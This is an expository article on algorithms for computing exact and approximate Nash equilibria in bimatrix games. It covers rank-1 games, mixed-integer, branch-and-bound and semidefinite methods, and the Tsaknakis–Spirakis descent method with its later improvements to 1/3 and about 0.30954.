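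One product is enough to create a spurious local minimum. In the example game,

$$R+C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2\\0.2&1.6\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2. Now subtract 0.2 from the row player's payoffs in the second column and 0.2 from the column player's payoffs in the second row. The regrets stay the same, but the sum of the matrices now has a single nonzero entry, 1.2, in the bottom right corner, and its rank is 1. The remaining product is $1.2ab$, the term that gives the loss its saddle.

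For a rank-1 game, the program maximises a product of two linear functions plus a linear function over linear constraints, a type of problem that is NP-hard in general. Adsul and colleagues nevertheless prove that an exact equilibrium of such a game can be found in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Their method does not use descent on the loss.

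If $C=-R+dh^\top$, the column player's payoffs against $x$ are $-x^\top R+(x^\top d)h^\top$. Replacing $x^\top d$ with a guessed value $\lambda$ gives $-x^\top R+\lambda h^\top$. The term $\lambda h^\top$ does not depend on $x$, so subtracting it from every row of $R$ does not change the row player's best responses. The result is a zero-sum game, which a linear program solves. The solution contains a strategy $x(\lambda)$ for the row player, and if $x(\lambda)^\top d=\lambda$, the solution is an equilibrium of the original game.

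The search starts with $\lambda$ between the smallest and largest entries of $d$ and halves this interval at each step, raising $\lambda$ if $x(\lambda)^\top d$ is larger than $\lambda$ and lowering it if smaller. The search always closes in on a crossing because the solutions for all values of $\lambda$ form a connected path that starts on one side of the condition $x^\top d=\lambda$ and ends on the other. Once the interval contains no bend of the path, the method computes the crossing exactly.

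In the shifted example game, $x^\top d$ is the probability $a$. Action 2 is still dominant for the row player, so the zero-sum game gives $a=1$ for every guess $\lambda$, and only $\lambda=1$ is consistent. The column player's best response is then action 2, which completes the equilibrium. The wrong corner corresponds to $\lambda=0$, which is inconsistent because the zero-sum game still gives $a=1$.

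Rank-1 games are easy to solve, but their landscapes can be complicated. In *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012), von Stengel constructed rank-1 games with $n$ actions per player and $2^n-1$ equilibria. When each player has 20 actions, the loss of these games has more than a million separate global minima.

The guarantee does not extend above rank 1. With two or more products, the search must guess several numbers at once, and Adsul and colleagues give an example in which binary search fails. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2014) proves that games of rank 3 or more are as hard to solve exactly as two-player games in general. Adsul and colleagues also cite a 2019 claim of the same result for rank 2.

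Approximate equilibria are easier to find. Kannan and Theobald's method finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game, but exponential in the rank. This difference between exact and approximate solutions surprised researchers, because earlier proofs that a class of games was hard to solve exactly had also shown that it was hard to approximate.

The rank of $R + C$ is only a rough guide to difficulty, however, because shifts that change no regret can lower it, as in the example game. *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019) gives a polynomial-time test for games that become rank-1 after such shifts or rescaling, including some that start with full rank. According to *Bilinear Games* (2011), an exact equilibrium can also be found in polynomial time if either $R$ or $C$ has constant rank, whatever the rank of $R + C$.

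### Searching with zero-one variables

For games with no such structure, one option is to search all possibilities systematically, discarding large groups at a time. The simplest way to set this up uses Nash's condition that every action either has probability 0 or is a best response, meaning that it earns the best payoff. Von Stengel writes this as a linear complementarity problem, a set of linear constraints plus the requirement that in certain pairs of non-negative numbers at least one must be 0.

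A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a variable $z_i$ that can only be 0 or 1. For each row $i$ it requires

$$x_i\le 1-z_i,\qquad 0\le\alpha-(Ry)_i\le U z_i,$$

where $U$ is the largest difference between two of the row player's payoffs. If $z_i=1$, the player does not use action $i$. If $z_i=0$, action $i$ must be a best response. The columns have matching constraints. Every feasible point is an equilibrium, so there are no local minima to get stuck in. The solver fixes some of the variables $z_i$, lets the others take any value between 0 and 1, and checks with a linear program whether a solution can still exist. If not, it drops every combination that contains those choices.

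In the example game, setting $z_1=0$ for the row player would require $\alpha=0$, since action 1 always has payoff 0. But $\alpha$ must be at least $0.2+0.6b$, the payoff from action 2, so the solver rules out $z_1=0$ for every $b$ at once. This also eliminates the wrong corner. The same argument rules out the column player's action 1, leaving only the equilibrium.

The drawback is the number of combinations, which can reach $2^{m+n}$ in a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. But the program can be used to select among equilibria. At an equilibrium, $\alpha+\beta$ is the sum of the players' payoffs, so a solver that maximises it finds the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

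Two older methods are the obvious alternatives. Support enumeration tries different sets of actions for each player, starting with small sets, and tests each combination with a linear program. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a path on which the complementarity condition holds for every action except one. On one such path in the example game, the row player starts with action 1, the column player responds with action 2, and the row player then switches to action 2, which completes the equilibrium. At the intermediate profile the sum of regrets is 0.8, twice its value at the wrong corner. The algorithm continues past this profile because it does not use the loss to choose its steps. Its weakness is that the path can grow exponentially with the size of the game, although this takes carefully constructed payoffs.

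When the first mixed-integer programs for Nash equilibria appeared in 2005, their developers compared them with Lemke–Howson and support enumeration. On games from GAMUT, a standard generator of test games, the mixed-integer search did better than Lemke–Howson but worse than support enumeration. The developers then built games whose equilibria all use a medium number of actions, so that support enumeration no longer benefits from trying small sets first. On these games the mixed-integer search was far faster than support enumeration but slower than Lemke–Howson.

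### Branch and bound on the probabilities

Spatial branch and bound works on the quadratic program itself. It replaces each product of two probabilities with a new variable $w$ and constrains $w$ by linear inequalities that the true product satisfies. For $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, these are $w\le a$, $w\le b$, $w\ge 0$ and $w\ge a+b-1$. The resulting linear program gives a lower bound on the sum of regrets over the region. If the bound is positive, the region contains no equilibrium and the solver discards it. Otherwise the solver cuts the region in two, tightens the inequalities for each part, and repeats.

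Because the minimum is known to be 0, a branch-and-bound solver can discard any region with a positive lower bound, even before it has found a good profile. Without a known minimum, it could discard a region only by comparing the region's bound with the best solution found so far.

In the example game the loss becomes $0.4+0.4(a+b)-1.2w$. Let $m$ be the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Since $w\le m$ and $a+b\ge 2m$, the loss is at least $0.4-0.4m$, which reaches 0 only at $a=b=1$. The first linear program therefore returns the equilibrium without any cutting. In the quarter of the square where both probabilities are at most 1/2, the inequalities tighten to $w\le a/2$ and $w\le b/2$. The lower bound on the loss there is 0.4, so the solver would discard that quarter, including the wrong corner, in one step.

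Larger games need many more cuts. The gap between $w$ and the true product is at most a quarter of the product of the two intervals' lengths, so the bounds become accurate only as the regions shrink, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of products. Low rank also helps here. If $R+C$ has rank $r$, the solver needs to cut only the ranges of the $r$ numbers $x^\top d_k$, because fixing them makes the objective linear.

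With three or more players, the payoffs contain products of three or more probabilities. A solver can handle these by using a quadratic constraint to set a new variable equal to the product of two probabilities, then multiplying that variable by the next probability. One algorithm passes such constraints, together with zero-one variables, to the commercial solver Gurobi. It always finds an equilibrium, and on random and GAMUT games it ran faster than both earlier algorithms with that guarantee and the best ones without it. A separate comparison of multiplayer formulations found no advantage in zero-one variables. The fastest program in that comparison used only continuous variables and outperformed every Gambit routine it was tested against, including `logit`.

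### Semidefinite relaxation

Another way to handle the products is to collect them in a matrix. If $s$ is the column vector formed by stacking $x$, $y$ and the number 1, then $ss^\top$ contains every product of two probabilities. This matrix has rank 1 and is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The equilibrium conditions are linear in its entries, so only the rank condition is not convex. Ahmadi and Zhang (2017) drop that condition in *Semidefinite Programming and Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, which leaves a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

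The basic version is useless on its own because, as Ahmadi and Zhang prove, every profile, equilibrium or not, appears in some feasible matrix. Without the rank condition, the entries that represent products of $x$ and $y$ can be as large as necessary, so the payoffs computed from them can exceed anything a player could get by deviating.

They therefore add constraints that every Nash equilibrium satisfies. Let $P$ be the block of the matrix that stands for $xy^\top$. Its rows must sum to the entries of $x$ and its columns to those of $y$, which makes it a probability distribution over pairs of actions. It must also be a correlated equilibrium, which means that if a mediator draws a pair of actions from $P$ and tells each player only their own action, neither player gains by disobeying. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which $P$ is a product of two independent strategies.

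These constraints alone solve the example game. A player told to use action 1 would always gain by using action 2 instead, so $P$ must put all its weight on the pair where both use action 2. Ahmadi and Zhang prove that in strictly competitive games, where any change that helps one player hurts the other, every feasible matrix contains an equilibrium.

In other games the guarantee depends on the rank of the solution:

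| Rank of the solution | What it yields, with payoffs between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | an exact equilibrium |
| 2 | a 5/11-equilibrium |
| 2, in a symmetric game with symmetry imposed | a symmetric 1/3-equilibrium |
| any, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ | an ε-equilibrium with $\varepsilon\le\frac{m+n}{2}(\lambda_2+\lambda_3+\dots)$ |

The rank-2 result rests on a simple picture. A rank-2 solution describes a mediator who chooses one of two profiles, $(x^1,y^1)$ with probability $\sigma$ or $(x^2,y^2)$ with probability $1-\sigma$. The averages $x$ and $y$ lose the coordination between the players, and the difference is

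$$P-xy^\top=\sigma(1-\sigma)(x^1-x^2)(y^1-y^2)^\top.$$

Each player's regret at $(x,y)$ is at most half the sum of the absolute values of these entries, which is at most $2\sigma(1-\sigma)$ and so at most 1/2.

Ahmadi and Zhang improve this to 5/11 by considering the two players' regrets separately. If both are at most 0.4, the averages suffice. If both are at least 0.4, each of the two original profiles gives each player a payoff of at least 0.6, so both profiles are 0.4-equilibria because no payoff exceeds 1. If only one player's regret exceeds 0.4, that player moves part way towards a best response, and the worst case is 5/11.

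A guarantee of 5/11 is weak, because even the wrong corner of the example game is a 0.2-equilibrium and would satisfy both rank-2 bounds. There is also no known polynomial-time method for finding a rank-2 solution. When Ahmadi and Zhang wrote their paper, such a method would have improved the best known bound for symmetric games, but Jaillet and Farina have since achieved a bound below 1/3 with a different method.

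To reduce the rank, Ahmadi and Zhang minimise one of two functions over the feasible matrices. One is the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries, whose smallest possible value is 2. The other is the "diagonal gap", the sum of the diagonal entries minus $x^\top x+y^\top y$, whose smallest possible value is 0. Only rank-1 matrices reach these values, so the global minima are again exactly the equilibria. Neither function is convex, so the search can again get stuck at local minima, now in a larger space. The algorithms replace the function with its linear approximation at the current point, solve the resulting semidefinite program, and repeat. Ahmadi and Zhang prove that the value never rises, but not that it reaches the minimum.

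They tested both algorithms on random games with payoffs between 0 and 1, using 100 games of each size and 20 rounds per game. The table shows the larger of the two players' regrets at the end.

| Game size | Square root, mean | Square root, worst | Diagonal gap, mean | Diagonal gap, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0702 | 0.0027 | 0.0448 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.0058 | 0.0373 | 0.0043 | 0.0266 |
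| 20 × 20 | 0.0046 | 0.0198 | 0.0032 | 0.0159 |

The averages are far better than the theory guarantees. In the 5 × 5 games the median diagonal gap was 0, though the worst run ended at 0.0448. More rounds lowered the regrets, so some of these runs were slow rather than stuck, but the figures do not show which. Each round took just under four seconds for a 20 × 20 game, so each game took more than a minute. Ahmadi and Zhang say they did not aim for a competitive solver.

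Unlike any descent method, the relaxation can prove statements about all equilibria at once. Every equilibrium corresponds to a feasible matrix, so the highest total payoff over the feasible matrices is an upper limit on the total payoff in any equilibrium. Similarly, if the minimum total probability of a set of actions over the feasible matrices is positive, every equilibrium uses at least one action in the set. The converse can fail, because a minimum of 0 may come from a matrix that does not correspond to an equilibrium. This test gave the right answer for 996 of 1,000 single actions and 4,465 of 4,500 pairs in 100 random 5 × 5 games, and for all 2,000 single actions and all 19,000 pairs in 100 random 10 × 10 games.

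### Adding a joint distribution

Yaji and Bhatnagar (2018), in *A bi-convex optimization problem to compute Nash equilibrium in n-player games*, also use a joint distribution as an extra variable, but they replace the constraints with penalties and allow any number of players. Their variables are a profile $x$ and a distribution $P$ over all combinations of actions. They minimise the sum of two functions:

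$$f(x,P)=\sum_i\sum_{s}\bigl(P(s)-x_i(s_i)\,P(s_{-i})\bigr)^2,\qquad K(P)=\sum_i\sum_j\max\{u_i(j,P_{-i})-u_i(P),\,0\}^2.$$

Here $s$ is a combination of actions, $P(s_{-i})$ is the probability that the players other than $i$ choose their parts of $s$, and $u_i(j,P_{-i})$ is player $i$'s payoff from always playing $j$ while the others follow $P$. The function $f$ is 0 exactly when $P$ is the distribution that results when the players play $x$ independently. The function $K$ is 0 exactly when no player would gain by committing to a single action before $s$ is drawn from $P$, which makes $P$ a coarse correlated equilibrium. When both are 0, $x$ is a Nash equilibrium.

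The advantage is that the sum is biconvex for any number of players, meaning convex in $x$ for fixed $P$ and convex in $P$ for fixed $x$. The drawback is that it needs one variable for every combination of actions, or 1,024 for ten players with two actions each, although the game's payoff table has ten times as many entries.

Yaji and Bhatnagar also prove that the function is invex, meaning that its gradient is 0 only at global minima. This does not rule out spurious local minima under the constraints. Both $f$ and $K$ are quadratic in $P$, so halving every entry of $P$ divides their sum by four. Shrinking $P$ therefore lowers the sum wherever it is positive, so the gradient cannot be 0 there. But shrinking $P$ violates the constraint that its entries add up to 1, so a descent method that stays within the constraints can stop at a point where the gradient is not 0.

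They prove that one such method, projected gradient descent, converges to partial optima, which are points where changing $x$ alone or $P$ alone cannot lower the function. They leave open whether a partial optimum can fail to be an equilibrium. They saw only equilibria in their simulations, but the games were small (two players with two or three actions each, and three players with two actions each), and the reported runs started from random points.

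In the example game, the extra variable $P$ does not remove the spurious local minimum. The function has a strict local minimum at which each player uses action 1 with probability 0.9996, while $P$ gives probability 0.98 to both using action 1 and 0.02 to both using action 2. This point is a partial optimum with a value of about 0.078, and projected descent started nearby ends there. If $P$ equals the product of the two strategies, $f$ vanishes and $K$ is McKelvey's function, which is 0.08 at the corner where both players use action 1. Moving a share $t$ of $P$ to the equilibrium pair of actions reduces $K$ to $0.08(1-t)^2$ but adds about $4t^2$ to $f$. Their sum is smallest at $t\approx0.02$, where it is only slightly below 0.08.

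The bad point exists because $K$ penalises distributions that players would want to deviate from but does not exclude them. Ahmadi and Zhang exclude them, which leaves the equilibrium as the only possible $P$ in the example game. In games with many correlated equilibria, there would still be many possible $P$, and minimising $f$ over them would still be a nonconvex problem.

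## Minimising the larger regret: the Tsaknakis–Spirakis method and its successors

A spurious local minimum is not an exact equilibrium, but in 2008 Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis showed that such points can still help find an ε-equilibrium of a bimatrix game. Their method runs descent on the maximum regret until it reaches any stationary point, spurious or not, then builds further profiles from the last linear program it solved. They proved that, for any δ > 0, at least one of these profiles has a maximum regret of at most 0.3393 + δ, and that the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/δ.

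Earlier polynomial-time methods had guaranteed 3/4, 1/2, 0.382 and 0.364. The 0.3393 guarantee then remained the best for about fifteen years. The later improvements to 1/3 and about 0.3095 keep the descent and change only the steps after it. All these guarantees are for payoffs between 0 and 1.

### The descent

The method's loss is the maximum regret $f=\max\{r_R,r_C\}$, where $r_R$ and $r_C$ are the regrets of the row and column players. This is the same quantity that the method's approximation guarantee bounds. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) explains the procedure clearly.

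Each round starts by making the two regrets equal. If the row player's regret is larger, the method keeps $y$ fixed and chooses the $x$ that minimises $r_R$ subject to $r_R\ge r_C$. This is a linear program, and solving it never raises the maximum regret. A profile with unequal regrets cannot be stationary, because the larger regret alone determines $f$, and moving that player's strategy slightly towards a best response lowers it.

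Next comes the choice of direction. Suppose both players move a small fraction of the way from $(x,y)$ towards another profile $(x',y')$. The row player's regret then changes at the rate

$$\max_{i\in B(y)}(Ry')_i-x'^\top Ry-x^\top Ry'+x^\top Ry-r_R(x,y),$$

where $B(y)$ is the set of the row player's best responses to $y$. Other actions do not matter, because they are behind by a fixed amount and cannot catch up within a small enough step. The column player's rate has the same form. With $x$ and $y$ fixed, both rates are maxima of linear functions of $(x',y')$, so a linear program finds the profile $(x',y')$ towards which the larger of the two rates is lowest. This is the steepest descent direction.

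If even this direction lowers $f$ at a rate of at most $\delta$, the method stops, and the current profile is a $\delta$-stationary point. Otherwise it moves the fraction $\delta/(\delta+2)$ of the way towards $(x',y')$ and starts the next round. It stops within $O(1/\delta^2)$ rounds. For the polynomial time bound, the linear program must also include actions that are within a small margin of being best responses. Otherwise, such an action could become the best response after a tiny move and force a shorter step.

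In the example game, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities with which the players use the dominant action 2, the row player's regret exceeds the column player's by $0.8(b-a)$. Equalising the regrets therefore raises the smaller probability to match the larger one. The descent then moves along the diagonal $a=b=t$, where the common regret is $0.2+0.4t-0.6t^2$. It ends at the wrong corner, $t=0$, with regret 0.2 if $t$ starts below 1/3, and at the equilibrium, $t=1$, if $t$ starts above 1/3.

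Starting points fail when both probabilities are below 1/3. These points cover 1/9 of the square, half the area that fails for the sum of regrets. Gradient flow on the sum went from $a=0.5$, $b=0.1$ to the wrong corner, but this starting point now succeeds because the first step moves it to $a=b=0.5$.

The maximum regret also needs a larger rescaling to remove its spurious minimum. The row player's payoffs must be multiplied by a factor above 9, whereas any factor above 3 was enough for the sum of regrets. With a factor of 4, the maximum regret still has a strict local minimum, now at $a=3/7$, $b=0$.

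### A stationary point can have regret 1/2

How bad can a stationary point be? Chen, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, answer this with a game of the same shape as the example game:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who uses action 2 always gets 1, so the only equilibrium is for both players to use it. When both use action 1, each gets 0.5 and has a regret of 0.5. This profile is stationary. If the row and column players shift probabilities $a$ and $b$ to action 2, the row player's regret changes at the rate $0.5(b-a)$ and the column player's at $0.5(a-b)$. These rates are opposite, so the larger regret never falls to first order.

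This point is not a local minimum, though. If both players shift the same probability $t$, the regret is $0.5(1-t^2)$, which starts with zero slope but falls to zero at the equilibrium. A small push along the diagonal therefore restarts the descent, provided that $t$ is larger than the tolerance δ. True local minima can have regret arbitrarily close to 1/2. If action 2 in the example game gave a payoff of 0.49 against action 1 and 1 against action 2, the wrong corner would be a strict local minimum with regret 0.49.

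No exact stationary point has a regret above 1/2, but a much simpler method guarantees the same bound. The row player starts with any strategy, the column player best-responds to it, and the row player best-responds to that. The row player then mixes its two strategies equally. The column player's response has zero regret against the first strategy and at most 1 against the second, so at most 1/2 against the mixture. The row player's regret is also at most 1/2, because half of the mixture is a best response.

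### Two dual strategies

The stationary point $(x_s,y_s)$ is useful beyond the regret it achieves, because the linear program that confirms it also has a dual solution. The program has one inequality for each best response of each player, and the dual solution assigns a weight to each inequality. Let $\rho$ be the total weight on the row player's inequalities and $1-\rho$ the total on the column player's. Dividing each player's weights by their total gives a mixed strategy $w$ for the row player and $z$ for the column player. The strategy $w$ is a best response to $y_s$, and $z$ is a best response to $x_s$.

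By linear programming duality, the following inequality holds for every profile $(x',y')$ when $(x_s,y_s)$ is exactly stationary:

$$f(x_s,y_s)\le\rho\bigl[w^\top Ry'-x'^\top Ry_s-x_s^\top Ry'+x_s^\top Ry_s\bigr]+(1-\rho)\bigl[x'^\top Cz-x'^\top Cy_s-x_s^\top Cy'+x_s^\top Cy_s\bigr].$$

A δ-stationary point satisfies the same inequality with δ added to the right-hand side. All the guarantees in this line of work come from substituting well-chosen profiles into this inequality.

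Take $x'=x_s$ and $y'=z$. The second bracket vanishes, and the first becomes

$$\lambda=w^\top Rz-x_s^\top Rz,$$

which is how much more the row player gets from $w$ than from $x_s$ when the column player uses $z$. So $f(x_s,y_s)\le\rho\lambda$. Taking $x'=w$ and $y'=y_s$ gives $f(x_s,y_s)\le(1-\rho)\mu$, where $\mu=w^\top Cz-w^\top Cy_s$ is the column player's corresponding gain. Whatever $\rho$ is, the smaller of these two bounds is at most

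$$\frac{\lambda\mu}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

Since $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are at most 1, this is at most 1/2, which proves the limit stated above.

A stationary profile with a large regret therefore requires large values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and these make the regrets at the dual profile $(w,z)$ small. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and at $(w,z)$ the row player gets at least $\lambda$ and the column player at least $\mu$, so their regrets are at most $1-\lambda$ and $1-\mu$. In the extreme case where the stationary profile has regret 1/2, both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ must equal 1, and $(w,z)$ is an exact equilibrium.

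In the example game, the descent stops at the wrong corner with regret 0.2. Action 2 is each player's only best response there, so both dual strategies are action 2, and the dual profile is the equilibrium. Here $\lambda=\mu=0.8$.

### Where 0.3393 comes from

If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are equal, the better of the two profiles already has a regret of at most 1/3. The stationary profile has a regret of at most $\lambda/2$ and the dual profile at most $1-\lambda$. The smaller of these bounds is largest at $\lambda=2/3$, where both are 1/3.

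The harder case is when the two differ, say $\lambda>\mu$. At $(w,z)$ the column player's regret can then be as large as $1-\mu$, while the row player's is at most $1-\lambda$. The row player can even this out by mixing some of $x_s$ back into $w$. The strategy $z$ is a best response to $x_s$, so the column player has no regret against that part of the mixture. If the row player uses $w$ with probability $p$ and $x_s$ otherwise, the column player's regret is at most $p(1-\mu)$ and the row player's is at most $1-p\lambda$. The two bounds are equal at $p=1/(1+\lambda-\mu)$, which gives

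$$\frac{1-\mu}{1+\lambda-\mu}.$$

If $\mu$ is larger, the column player mixes $z$ with $y_s$ in the same way.

The method outputs the better of the stationary profile and this mixture, so its guarantee is the largest value that the smaller of the two bounds can take:

$$\max_{0\le\mu\le\lambda\le1}\;\min\left\{\frac{\lambda\mu}{\lambda+\mu},\ \frac{1-\mu}{1+\lambda-\mu}\right\}\approx0.3393.$$

The maximum is at $\lambda\approx0.8128$ and $\mu\approx0.5825$. The excess over 1/3, about 0.006, comes entirely from the difference between the two players.

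The version that Deligkas and colleagues describe uses $\lambda$ and $\mu$ to decide which profile to return. In some cases it does not compare the regrets, so it can discard a better profile. If the descent in the example game starts exactly at the saddle $a=b=1/3$, it stops there with regret 0.267. The dual strategies are again the equilibrium, but $\lambda=\mu=0.533$, and for values between 1/2 and 2/3 the method returns the stationary profile. That profile satisfies the guarantee, but an implementation that computed the regrets of both profiles would return the equilibrium with almost no extra computation.

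### A game that attains the bound

The method performed far better than 0.3393 in experiments, and for over a decade nobody knew whether the analysis was too pessimistic. The worst result that researchers had reported was 0.3385. Chen, Deng and colleagues settled the question with a 3×3 game whose payoffs, rounded, are:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.439 | 0, 0.439 |
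| Row plays 2 | 0.439, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.583 |
| Row plays 3 | 0.439, 0 | 0.813, 1 | 0.813, 0.583 |

If both players play action 2, each gets 1, the highest payoff possible, so this is an equilibrium. Action 1 is strictly dominated by action 2 for both players, yet the profile where both play action 1 is a strict local minimum of the maximum regret, with value 0.3393. At that profile, action 3 for both players is a valid dual solution, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ take exactly their worst values. If the row player instead plays action 3 with probability 0.813 and action 1 otherwise, and the column player plays action 3, the regret is also 0.3393.

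Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that the maximum regret in this game never falls below 0.3393, however each player mixes their stationary and dual strategies. A better guarantee therefore needs strategies that are not mixtures of these four.

The result depends on which dual solution the linear program returns. Actions 2 and 3 give the same payoff against action 1, so both are best responses. Action 2 for both players also satisfies the duality inequality, with any $\rho$ between about 0.34 and 0.66. A solver that returned this solution would have found the equilibrium. The bound is tight in the sense that the method does not rule out the bad choice.

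Deleting dominated actions beforehand would solve this game, but it doesn't work in general, because the same paper gives a 4×4 game that attains the bound and has no dominated actions. In that game's stationary profile, both players mix actions 1 and 2 equally, and the dual strategies mix actions 3 and 4 equally.

### How often the bad case occurs

The conditions for attaining 0.3393 are linear in the payoffs once the stationary profile and dual strategies are fixed. Chen, Deng and colleagues therefore used linear programming to generate bad games, then ran the method on them.

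In one experiment they ran it from about 19 million starting points across 49 generated games with three to six actions per player. Only two runs, both in 3×4 games, ended with a regret above 0.01, and in both the regret was above 0.339. These figures are for the final output, after the mixing step, so they do not show how often the descent itself stopped at a bad point.

In a second experiment, each run of the method started from the bad stationary point with every probability shifted by up to 0.01. The point counted as stable if every run returned to it.

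| Game size | Games tested | Games with a stable bad point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1,000 | 752 |
| 5 × 5 | 600 | 101 |
| 7 × 7 | 300 | 32 |
| 10 × 10 | 150 | 0 |
| 15 × 15 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 × 20 | 50 | 0 |

Most of the bad points are stable in the smallest games but unstable in the larger ones. The trend is probably exaggerated, because a single escape makes a point count as unstable and the number of perturbed starts grew with the size of the game, from 64 for a 3×3 game to 5,776 for a 20×20 game. For the 885 games with a stable bad point, the experimenters drew new random starting points outside the small neighbourhood, and in every game at least 95 per cent of these runs ended at a better profile. They advise perturbing a bad result slightly and continuing, and restarting from a random point if the method returns to it.

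They also ran three other algorithms on 1,860 generated games, 20 times each:

- In fictitious play, each player repeatedly best-responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. The median regret was about 0.001.
- In regret matching, players choose actions more often the better those actions would have done in the past. This found an exact equilibrium in every game. All the generated games had an equilibrium in pure strategies, which makes the task easier for it.
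- An algorithm by Artur Czumaj and co-authors solves zero-sum games built from the two payoff matrices, and adjusts the result if its regret is above about 0.38. It ended at 0.3393 in every run.

Fictitious play and regret matching do well on these games, but the games were generated to be hard for a different method. The worst-case guarantee of fictitious play after a fixed number of rounds is only 1/2.

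The algorithm of Czumaj and co-authors does not use descent, so its result is more informative. In the 3×3 game above, each player limits the opponent's best payoff most by playing action 1. If both do so, they reach the profile where the descent gets stuck. The regret there is 0.3393, below the algorithm's threshold of 0.38, so the algorithm makes no adjustment.

### From 0.3393 to 1/3

Deligkas and colleagues looked for the cases in which the original construction fails to guarantee a regret of at most 1/3. The stationary profile is good enough if either $\lambda$ or $\mu$ is at most 1/2, or if both are at most 2/3, because the bound $\lambda\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$ is then at most 1/3. The dual profile is good enough if both are at least 2/3. The only remaining case has one of them between 1/2 and 2/3 and the other above 2/3.

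If $\lambda$ is the smaller one, the row player's payoff at $(w,z)$ may be too low. The new idea is to take the equal mixture of the column player's two strategies, $\hat y=(y_s+z)/2$, and compute a best response $\hat w$ to it. Let $t$ be the amount by which $\hat w$ beats $w$ against $\hat y$, and let $v$ be the amount by which it falls short of $w$ against $y_s$. Because $\hat y$ weights $y_s$ and $z$ equally, $\hat w$ earns $v+2t$ more than $w$ does against $z$. Its payoff against $z$ is therefore at least $\lambda+v+2t$.

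If $v+t$ is large enough and $\hat w$ does not lower the column player's payoff too much, the row player can mix $w$ and $\hat w$ so that both players get at least $(\lambda+\mu)/2$ when the column player plays $z$. Both regrets are then at most $1-(\lambda+\mu)/2$. The stationary profile has a regret of at most $\lambda\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$, which is at most $(\lambda+\mu)/4$. The smaller of the bounds $1-(\lambda+\mu)/2$ and $(\lambda+\mu)/4$ is never more than 1/3, and both equal 1/3 when $\lambda+\mu=4/3$.

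If those conditions fail, the row player keeps $w$ and the column player mixes $\hat y$ with $z$. The proof for this case is longer and uses a further bound on the stationary profile, obtained by substituting $x'=\hat w$ and $y'=y_s$ into the duality inequality.

In the 3×3 game above, $\mu$ is smaller, so the roles are reversed. The extra best response is the column player's action 2, and the method combines it with that player's action 3 against the row player's action 3. The regret falls from 0.339 to 0.187.

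The new guarantee is also tight. Chen, Deng and colleagues changed the payoffs of their 3×3 game so that $\lambda=1/2$ and $\mu=1$. The rule for $\lambda\le1/2$ then returns the stationary profile, whose regret is exactly 1/3. They also constructed games on which the algorithm uses its new part, with $\hat w$, and returns a profile whose regret is as close to 1/3 as desired.

### Below 1/3

In October 2026 Li and Li lowered the guarantee for all bimatrix games to about 0.30954. They keep the descent and add two operations that each minimise the maximum regret over a restricted set of profiles.

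SimpleMixing fixes one player's strategy and chooses the other's to minimise the maximum regret $f$. With one strategy fixed, $f$ is convex, and a linear program finds its exact minimum. The dual gives another strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed. This strategy is a best response to the opponent's newly chosen one whenever its weight in the dual is positive.

OptimalMixing searches over all mixtures of the stationary and dual strategies, with a separate mixing probability for each player. This problem is not convex, but it has only two variables whatever the size of the game, and an algorithm can solve it to any accuracy $\tau$ in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\tau$.

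The full algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the descent to get the stationary profile $(x_s,y_s)$ and the dual strategies $w$ and $z$.
2. Fix $w$ and apply SimpleMixing, which gives a column strategy $y_1$ and a new row strategy $w_1$ from the dual. Fix $z$ and do the same, which gives $x_1$ and $z_1$.
3. Repeat with $w_1$ and $z_1$ fixed, which gives $y_2$ and $x_2$.
4. Apply OptimalMixing to the four strategies from step 1.
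5. Return the profile with the smallest maximum regret among $(w,y_1)$, $(x_1,z)$, $(w_1,y_2)$, $(x_2,z_1)$ and the result of step 4.

On the 3×3 game above, step 4 cannot get the regret below 0.3393 if the dual strategies are action 3. But with the row player fixed at action 3, SimpleMixing chooses action 2 for the column player with probability 0.84 and action 1 otherwise, which gives a regret of 0.158. The row player's only best response to that mixture is action 2, so $w_1$ is action 2. With the row player fixed at action 2, the next call to SimpleMixing chooses action 2 for the column player as well, which is the equilibrium.

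Li and Li prove the guarantee by contradiction. Suppose that all five candidates have a regret above some number $r$. Each linear program gives an inequality that holds for every strategy of one or both players, and Li and Li substitute the strategies from one step into the inequalities from another. They then eliminate the strategies and payoffs, which leaves inequalities in $r$ and five dual weights, one for each linear program. A numerical search suggested that these inequalities stop being solvable at $r\approx0.30954$, and computer checks in exact arithmetic proved that no solution exists above that value. The inequalities have a solution at the threshold, but Li and Li do not show that it corresponds to a game, so the algorithm's true worst case could be lower.

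OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, did much of this work. It proposed and refined candidate algorithms, formulated the properties of the operations, developed the proof, and wrote the programs that check it. It built on LegoNE, an earlier framework by Li, Li and Xiaotie Deng. LegoNE treats an algorithm as a sequence of standard operations and reduces finding its worst-case regret to an optimisation problem whose size does not depend on the game. Its creators had already used it to lower the best guarantee for three-player games from 0.6 to 0.5.

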